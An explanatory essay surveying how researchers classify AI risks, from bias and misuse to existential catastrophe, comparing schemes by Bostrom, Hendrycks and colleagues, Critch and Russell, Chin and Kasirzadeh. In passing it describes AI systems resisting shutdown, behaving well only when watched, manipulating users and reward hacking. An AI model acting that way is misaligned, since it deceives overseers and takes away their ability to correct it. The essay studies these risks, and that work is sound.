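# How AI safety researchers classify AI risks, from bias and misuse to human extinction

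## The 2023 extinction statement and the terms used to sort AI risks

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems already discriminate against job applicants or help fraudsters imitate a relative's voice. Other harms have not happened yet, and the most severe is that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Researchers in AI safety, a field that developed around the more severe risks, have sorted AI risks by cause, size and who is responsible. They disagree about whether extinction should be its own category.

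Concern about human extinction from AI reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors who study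 pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research at the time and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, nor did any other leader of Meta.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could still sign. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few worked at the leading companies. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it (*What open letters have been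 written about AI safety?*). The Center's sentence contains no demand this specific. Signing it is evidence that a person took extinction from AI seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was, how they thought it might happen or what they wanted governments to do.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center wanted to open up that discussion and show those who shared the worry how many others did. Hendrycks described the release to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

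The press release had a blunter headline, which put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the text, though, Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that societies were already grappling with. The same day, Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch reported a longer list from him that included systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization. He said all of these were important and urgent too, adding, "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* repeated the point and mentioned the Center's support for several policy proposals from AI ethics researchers.

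The 2023 statement compares extinction from AI with other threats of enormous size, which have nothing else in common with it, while Hendrycks's list compares it with other harms from AI, many of them far smaller. A health minister could fully accept the statement's comparison and still have no view on whether to spend a fixed AI budget on checking hiring software for bias or on extinction research.

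The entries on the list also overlap. Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks told CBS MoneyWatch AI could help create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Using AI to create such a weapon would be both malicious use and weaponization, and in the worst case it could lead to extinction. Sorting the risks therefore requires separate terms for how large a harm is and how it comes about.

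### Terms for the size of a harm

The term "existential risk" comes from philosophy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Among personal risks, a car theft is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, engineers tell a superintelligent AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

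Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable" development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. It also wouldn't necessarily be a disaster if humans evolved into a different species with equally good lives. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

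On all these definitions, extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. Ord adds two others, a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia with no way out. Bostrom's 2013 scheme has four classes, which he defines by reference to "technological maturity", roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that a civilization could reach:

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
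- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had covered only extinction. The Center's sentence also covers only extinction, so it leaves out much of what philosophers mean by existential risk.

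Greaves gives more concrete cases. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced technology never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. The second case also shows why the category is hard to apply in practice, since people living just after such a takeover could not know that it was permanent. If the regime fell after 30 years, the takeover would have been a terrible but recoverable disaster. To judge whether an event is existential, people therefore have to forecast everything that comes after it as well as assess the damage.

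"Catastrophic risk" is a looser term, usually meaning a risk of very large harm from which recovery may be possible. *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, but generally covers events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Only some of these events would cause extinction. Bostrom gives a world war fought with conventional weapons as an example of a global disaster that is not existential. An AI example would be a pathogen that terrorists design with an AI model's help and that kills millions before vaccines contain it. Authors use different thresholds, some based on deaths and others on money, so a figure from one source does not apply to another.

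The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gave a reason to distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit saw a much larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war rules out all later human history. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war.

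"Societal-scale risk" is the broadest of the size terms. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy published weeks after the Center's statement, Critch and Russell (2023) distinguish harms to individuals from harms on the scale of an entire society, but they count harms to individuals and groups as societal-scale when they are sufficiently widespread. One of their examples is the 2010 "flash crash", when stock-trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash was societal-scale but far from existential, and people intervened to reverse the damage. Existential and catastrophic risks are also societal-scale, which is why the Center could write of "other" societal-scale risks.

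### Terms for the cause of a harm

Another set of terms classifies harms by their source. Malicious use, or misuse, means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, as in the bioweapon case. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as Bostrom's calculating machine does. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Structural risk arises from competition, incentives or dependence on AI, with no single system or person at fault. The flash crash is a small example. Some researchers call this systemic risk, but European Union law uses that phrase more narrowly, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models.

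The cause of an AI risk does not determine its size. Malicious use ranges from phone scams to an engineered plague, and misalignment ranges from a chatbot that flatters its users to an AI system that kills people. The term "present harms" usually means discrimination, false information, fraud and other damage that AI systems already do. It describes when the harm occurs, not its cause or size.

### Two research communities

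Two groups of researchers do most of the work on these risks, and they tend to start from opposite ends of the range. Critch and Russell trace the early warnings behind AI safety research to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1960, Wiener worried about whether the purpose people put into a machine would match what they wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the modern field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AI more intelligent than humans could end in catastrophe. The field also owes much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives existential risk high priority.

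In 2016 Dario Amodei, later a signatory of the Center's statement, and colleagues turned the concern into an engineering agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They listed five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check;
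- letting systems explore safely;
- keeping them reliable in situations unlike their training.

All of these occur in ordinary products as well as in stories about superintelligence. That may be part of why researchers could work on them for years with little mention of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) said there was no known technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

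*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) found no independent conference for AI safety, only workshops and panels at large machine-learning meetings such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Much of the discussion took place elsewhere, and an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarized in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), followed the community through online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues describe its members as people who want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes that description and observes that even definitions of AI safety that begin with accidents and misuse in general sometimes go on to single out existential risk. Some people who work on AI safety use the term to mean preventing any harm from AI, while others use it to mean preventing the worst harms.

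AI ethics research draws on the ethics of technology and on science and technology studies, the study of how technology and society shape each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal growth of AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s, when organizations began to adopt AI systems. Ethics researchers study bias in data and models, legal responsibility for harm, and whether people affected by an automated decision can understand it. Their best-known venues are the conferences FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). In Roytburg and Miller's sketch, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions and historical inequalities around the system. Their remedies also differ, with ethics researchers favoring regulation, changes to institutions, and a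 role in design for affected people.

Critch and Russell, whose main concern is safety, describe a fictional case that shows how safety and ethics researchers might differ. Employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm and arrest more of them, so the predictions come true. A safety researcher might reasonably ask how to detect and break the feedback loop, while an ethics researcher might just as reasonably ask why anyone let employers use arrest predictions at all.

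Roytburg and Miller also find common ground between the ethics field's work on transparency and the safety field's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, since both deal with systems that people cannot see into. But more than four in five collaborations in their sample stayed within one camp. They connect the split to two complaints. One is the distraction argument, that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. The other, from engineers, is that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose work *Studying People to Study AI* cites, identify four common patterns in relations between individual researchers: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical attempts to build bridges. Atoosa Kasirzadeh had signed the 2023 statement.

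### Classifying, ranking and addressing the risks

Disputes about AI risk often conflate how to classify the risks, how to rank them, and whether to address them together. Classifying a risk means describing the kind of harm it involves, including its size and cause. Bostrom's 2002 grid classifies risks by scope and intensity, and he treats probability as a third dimension. Two people can therefore agree that extinction from AI belongs in the global, terminal box even if one puts its chance at 10 percent and the other at one in a million.

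Ranking risks requires those probabilities and a view of how much each loss would matter. Bostrom argued in 2013 that existential risks are more serious than any others of equal probability, largely because they would prevent future people from living. His most conservative estimate was 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Someone who gives no weight to people who will never exist can accept existential risk as a category but disagree with how he ranks it.

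Whether to address the risks together depends mostly on the remedies. A government can adopt a measure that reduces both fraud and loss of control without deciding which matters more, but someone has to choose between remedies that need the same scarce researchers or legislative time. Hendrycks addressed this competition with his "yes/and", arguing that societies can manage several risks at once. He listed the risks in no order of importance.

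## Classifications built by reasoning about causes, actors and severity

The entries on Hendrycks's list overlap because they describe different aspects of risk. Systemic bias is an outcome, malicious use is a cause, a cyberattack is a means of doing harm, and extinction is a degree of severity. A ministry that assigned each entry to a separate team could not tell from the list which risks no team covered.

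Researchers have also built classifications by choosing a sorting principle first and deriving the categories from it. Some classify harms by cause, some by who is accountable, and some by both cause and potential severity. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at MIT, has one taxonomy for causes and another for areas of harm.

In an invented case, a developer racing a rival to release a powerful AI model postpones a security upgrade to save time and money. Thieves break in and copy the model. A criminal gang uses the copy to find weaknesses in hospital software, locks the patient records of dozens of hospitals and demands a ransom. Surgeons cancel operations and some patients die, even though the AI never malfunctions.

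### Misuse, accident and structure

The simplest scheme has two categories, misuse and accident. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this scheme the prevailing approach and argued that it tends to capture only the immediate cause of the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

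They added what they call a structural perspective, which looks at incentives and works in two directions. In one direction, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the other state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made war more likely without any misuse or accident, and the war itself might not involve AI weapons.

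Existing incentives also shape how people build and use AI. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure to take risks.

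Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for when structure matters. If changing one person's behavior would greatly reduce the risk, it makes sense to focus on that person. If the risk would stay about the same, it makes more sense to examine the situation, as someone studying an avalanche might ask why the slope became so steep rather than which skier set it off.

In the hospital case, the gang's attack is plainly misuse. It isn't an accident in this sense, since the model did what its users wanted. The structural part is the pressure on both the developer and its rival. If the developer had been more careful, the rival might have lost a model instead. A government that saw only misuse would probably fund the police, but one that also looked at incentives might set a security standard for both companies, so that neither could gain by cutting corners.

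In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, however, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author describe structure as a lens for examining any risk, rather than a third category alongside misuse and accident. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. They note that the Uber crash also counts as an accident. Some risks involve incentives alone, such as a future in which competent, well-meaning companies gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise go out of business.

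A further weakness of the original pair of categories is that negligence fits neither. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) wrote that he expects developers to deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it personally. He argued that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" sounds more as if nobody did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because newcomers often assume that if AI kills everyone, somebody must have wanted it to, and he needs a term for the case in which nobody did.

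The gap is real, though much of this exchange is about the connotations of a word. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests filling the gap with a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On this scale, the developer in the hospital case was reckless if its managers knew that thieves might exploit the delay, and negligent if they didn't know but should have.

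### Four causes of catastrophe

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort catastrophic risks into four groups by what they call proximate cause. They give competition its own group and separate the failures of organizations from those of AI systems.

*Malicious use* has an intentional cause. It includes terrorists using AI to engineer a pandemic and governments using it for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. *AI race* has an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. *Organizational risks* have an accidental cause, such as a bug, a leak or a weak safety culture. *Rogue AIs* have an internal cause, the system's own goals. A rogue AI might pursue a flawed objective to extremes, seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, or behave well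 only while people are watching.

The race category rests on the idea that individually sensible choices can be disastrous for everyone involved. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give weapons more autonomy, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10 percent risk. Their rivals face the same choice, so both sides may end up running a risk of extinction that neither wanted.

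Organizational risks are a separate category because accidents also happen without competition. The space race had largely faded by the time the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people, although it faced no significant competitive pressure. In a milder example from AI, OpenAI researchers training a model to write uplifting text accidentally flipped the sign of its reward during a code cleanup, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

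Three of the four causes, all but rogue AI, appear in the hospital case. A race led the developer to cut security, an organizational failure let the thieves in, and the gang used the model maliciously. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same chain of events, up to the point where someone malicious obtains the model, to illustrate how the risks interact. They call all four causes proximate, but in the ordinary sense only the gang's attack was the proximate cause of the patients' deaths. Someone who had to choose one category would choose malicious use, which would leave out the race and the organizational failure.

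The theft is also awkward to classify. The thieves acted on purpose, but Hendrycks and colleagues put stolen models under organizational risks, whose cause is supposed to be accidental. This is practical, since the developer is the one who can improve its security, but it means they sometimes sort harms by who could have prevented them rather than who intended them.

### Sorting by accountability

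Critch and Russell made accountability their explicit principle. They sort by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw "fault trees" to make sure that they have covered every way a machine can fail. Each branch is a yes-or-no question, so every case has to end up somewhere. Starting from any AI technology that causes harm on a societal scale, they ask:

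1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the type is *willful indifference*, meaning that they let harm happen as a side effect of a goal such as profit.
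5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, the type is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, it is *state weaponization*.

The stories illustrating these types are mostly about ordinary products. One describes an impact that was bigger than expected. A chatbot for people under stress does well in a six-month trial, its makers release it for free, and more than half of all people in their twenties start using it. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and because whole groups of friends receive the same advice, they quit their jobs or drop out of college together. In another story, the makers of an email assistant plan for a large impact but not a harmful one. The assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending people, and over several years it makes much of the population anxious and distrustful.

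Diffusion of responsibility covers the 2010 flash crash, the self-fulfilling arrest predictions and human extinction. In Critch and Russell's story of a "production web", competing companies automate their management and then almost everything else, because firms that keep human workers can't match the prices of automated ones. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. At first most people live better, but the companies gradually stop needing to please anyone, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on those companies for their basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the worst version humanity dies out, though no company set out to harm anybody.

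The hospital case is hard to place in the tree, which doesn't cover harm too small to count as societal. If the harm is large enough, the first answers are that one company created the model and presumably expected it to have a major impact. The type then depends on what the company's managers believed. If they saw no substantial risk to society, the result was "worse than expected". If they knew what criminals could do with a stolen copy and delayed the upgrade anyway, it was "willful indifference". If the model had been only a research prototype, the result would have been "bigger than expected", a type that includes lab leaks.

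The questions leave out the gang because they are about the people who created the AI, and the gang only stole it. Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponization does cover AI that criminals get hold of, such as a delivery drone's software that someone adapts so the drone carries explosives. The hospital attack fits that description, but their tree puts it under one of the developer's failings. Neither classification reflects the race, since none of the questions is about why the developer cut its security.

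### Severity and other dimensions

Two papers from 2025 classify risks by more than one principle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, combines three causes with three levels of severity. The causes are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Systemic risk is roughly the same as structural risk and includes mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and people losing skills because they rely on AI.

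They treat competition as an amplifier, a condition that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Their other amplifiers are accidents, corporate indifference, failures to coordinate and the unpredictability of AI progress. This approach fits the hospital case well, because the cause was misuse, and the race and the developer's indifference to security amplified it.

Severity is less straightforward. Grey and Segerie's lowest level covers individual and local harms, which they say already affect between thousands and hundreds of thousands of people. Risks become catastrophic when they affect about 10 percent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, over a wide area. The highest level is existential. If the gang's attack disrupted care for 5 million people, it would be too large for the lowest level and far too small for the next. Grey and Segerie also don't keep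 strictly to their threshold. They describe catastrophic risks as affecting "millions to billions of people", and one of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system. If the effects stayed within one country, such an attack could reach 800 million people only in China or India.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and describes each risk along seven dimensions:

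- *Intent*: whether someone meant to cause harm.
- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful.
- *Entity*: whether a human, an AI or a combination of the two acted.
- *Polarity*: whether the harm came from one agent or from many interacting.
- *Linearity*: whether it followed a direct path or came about through feedback loops and cascades.
- *Reach*: whether it stayed with those involved or spilled over to others.
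- *Order*: whether it was a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin applies them to six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. "Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, which is a different threshold from Grey and Segerie's.

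Classifying risks by dimensions lets researchers match remedies to a feature that several risks share. Companies can check who their customers are to reduce intentional harm, and investigators can study past failures to reduce unintentional harm. For harm that spreads through feedback loops, engineers need methods that analyze whole systems rather than single components.

Chin describes cyber offense as intentional, competent, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order, and leaves open whether a human or an AI carries it out. Most of these labels fit the hospital attack, but "internalized" is questionable because the patients had no part in building, stealing or using the model. The profile also leaves out the race. Chin treats racing as a source of geopolitical conflict, but that entry is about rivalry between countries.

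Chin's second method handles the case better. It traces a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For cyber offense, the hazard is a model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. The theft fits between the hazard and the event. Each step also allows for a different measure: limiting what the model can do, strengthening the hospitals' defenses, and limiting the damage after an attack.

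Classifying a risk on each dimension takes judgment. Chin's detailed profile of gradual loss of control lists its order as variable, while the summary table lists it as first-order. Chin also acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that others might be useful.

### Where bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and extinction land

The five schemes place four familiar concerns as follows.

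| Scheme | Bias | Misinformation | Cyberattacks | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: misuse, accident, structure | Accident | Misuse, for example through deepfakes | Misuse when criminals automate phishing; structural when AI pushes states to escalate | Left out; nuclear war comes closest |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: four causes | Mentioned in passing, as prejudice that AI could make permanent | Malicious use | AI race, as cyberwarfare | No category; a possible result of several causes |
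| Critch and Russell: accountability | Diffusion of responsibility, or willful indifference | Willful indifference | Criminal or state weaponization, if the AI's creators intend harm | No category; the main story is under diffusion of responsibility |
| Grey and Segerie: cause and severity | Individual or local harm | Misuse; systemic when it erodes shared knowledge | Misuse, with catastrophic severity at worst | Existential severity, whatever the cause |
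| Chin: seven dimensions | Left out | No entry; false beliefs appear only as a related risk | An entry of its own | The result of sudden loss of control |

Misinformation changes category the most from one scheme to another. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind propagandists who spread falsehoods on purpose, while Critch and Russell mean companies that tolerate falsehoods because they make money. Both happen, so the two schemes don't contradict each other. Misinformation is a result, so any scheme that sorts by cause has to split it up. The same is true of cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss them mainly as acts of war, but an attack by a ransom gang would fit better under their category of malicious use.

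These classifications cover bias least well. Chin's scheme omits it and that of Hendrycks and colleagues gives it only a marginal place, largely because both cover only catastrophic risks. This doesn't imply that bias is unimportant, but an official who used either scheme as a checklist for AI risk in general would overlook hiring software that rejects qualified applicants. Critch and Russell define societal harm broadly enough to include such cases.

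Only Grey and Segerie use severity as one of their sorting principles, so only their scheme has a clear place for extinction. The other schemes treat extinction as a possible result of the causes they list. Chin's treatment is the narrowest because it links extinction to a single superintelligent AI. A reader who relied on Chin's entry for sudden loss of control would miss Critch and Russell's main extinction story, which involves many AI systems and no villain.

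### Exposing gaps, assigning responsibility and judging likelihood

A classification is useful when it reveals something people overlooked. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AI by whether the danger arose on purpose, by mistake or from the system's environment, and by whether it arose before or after deployment. Critch and Russell noticed that this earlier scheme presumed a single intention behind each system. When many companies build systems with different aims and the harm comes from their interaction, there may be no single intention to examine. Their question about whether there is a unified group covers those cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective also covers overlooked harms, those in which nobody misuses AI and nothing malfunctions. It led them to recommend that social scientists and historians join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy.

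Classifications can also help to assign responsibility, though the right one depends on who is using it. A prosecutor in the hospital case needs a scheme that begins with the gang. A legislator writing security rules for AI companies would get more from Critch and Russell's questions about what the developer expected. Neither scheme would help much with a treaty to slow a race between countries, and the structural perspective is a better starting point for that.

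These classifications don't show that a risk is real or likely. Critch and Russell point out that one could sort AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would put every harm into one of two categories but teach nobody anything. Even a sensible tree has a branch for state weaponization whether or not any state ever builds such a weapon, and the production web is a made-up story meant to show how a type of harm could happen. Chin says that the paper assigns neither probability nor severity to its risks. As a result, weapons of mass destruction and cyber offense have almost identical profiles, differing only in whether a human has to carry out the attack. For sudden loss of control, Chin had to take the path to extinction from a work of fiction, because people who argue for that risk seldom spell out the physical steps.

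Evidence about how likely these risks are has to come from outside the classifications, and it can change while the categories stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues cite researchers who, in 2022, modified an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. This is good evidence that AI can suggest dangerous molecules, but little evidence about whether a terrorist could make and release one.

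Grey and Segerie report that, as of late 2024, a US national commission had found that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. They also report that 46 biosecurity and biology experts predicted AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later tests showed that it already had, although such tests leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. Neither finding changes the classification of biological weapons as a misuse risk.

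## Whether existential risk is a separate kind of risk or the far end of a scale

Most of these classifications treat extinction as one possible result of several causes, which suggests that it differs from other AI harms only in size. Many people who study existential risk think it also differs in kind. The answer could affect, for example, whether a government decides that the agency that investigates biased hiring software should also help prepare for an AI takeover.

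### Reasons to treat existential risk separately

One reason is permanence. Investors recover from a market crash and countries rebuild after a war, but nobody recovers from extinction. Another is the loss of future generations, the main reason why Bostrom ranked existential risks first. On many moral theories, he added, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.)

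People also can't learn from a first existential catastrophe, because either nobody would be left to investigate it or the survivors would have no way to use what they found. As Bostrom pointed out in 2002, attitudes to risk come from trial and error with wars, droughts and epidemics, which have happened many times. Airlines learn in a similar way, by fixing the faults that investigators find after a crash.

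Finally, unlike a faulty car, a capable misaligned AI might try to avoid a recall. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If an AGI's goals conflicted with human values, it might seek power and resist people who tried to control it.

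Permanence and the loss of future generations concern the severity of a risk. The lack of a second chance also follows from severity, though it means people must rely on forecasts, tests and near misses. Resistance to correction concerns how harm happens, and it can occur at any level of severity. An AI agent might evade a shutdown and only delete a company's files, while an engineered plague might kill everyone without any AI resisting correction. Preventing such resistance would therefore reduce some small harms and some existential risks, but not the risk of such a plague.

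The argument about learning is weaker if smaller failures come before large ones. Developers who catch a weak AI system evading shutdown can study the failure while it does little harm. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI might behave well while people were watching. Developers would then learn less, and the first clear failure might come from a system that was already too powerful to stop.

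### Reasons to treat it as the end of a scale

According to Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by how far the damage spreads and whether people can recover from it. She cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not regard as "existentially serious".

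But spread and recovery are both matters of degree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral damage. An event that killed 99 million would fall just short, but governments would have little reason to prepare for it differently. Extinction has a sharp boundary, because either some people survive or none do, but the other forms of existential catastrophe are matters of degree. A world dictatorship, for example, could last for more or less time and cause more or less misery.

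Because one cause can produce harms of very different sizes, the same remedy can help across much of the scale. Better computer security protects both a single clinic and a continent's electricity supply, which gives governments a practical reason not to divide their work on AI risks by severity.

The two views are compatible. Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone implies that the loss of the last 1 percent would be far worse than the loss of the first 99. Extinction could still result from the same chain of causes as lesser harms. For AI, the more useful question is whether ordinary harms such as misinformation and job losses could cause extinction, or only something as unusual as a superintelligent AI.

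### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh calls the conventional view of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the risk is of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people so that they can't switch it off. Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

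Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. The two hypotheses rest on different assumptions:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
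| Where the trouble starts | One misaligned superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, none of which threatens humanity alone |
| How it spreads | The AI quickly reaches almost every essential system | Disruptions spread along particular links, for example from power grids to financial markets |
| Why nobody stops it | Each gain in resources makes the AI better at gaining more | Disruptions reinforce one another, and society loses its ability to correct them |

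A person could doubt that anyone will build a superintelligent AI and still accept the accumulative hypothesis, but they would have to believe that the harms pile up faster than people repair them and that the final collapse is permanent.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation has already destabilized. People riot, and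 governments can't restore order because the public no longer trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier, smaller harms contribute. It also stops where recovery looks extremely hard, and gives no reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

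Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilizations. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency that disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered.

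### Polycrisis and existential risk factors

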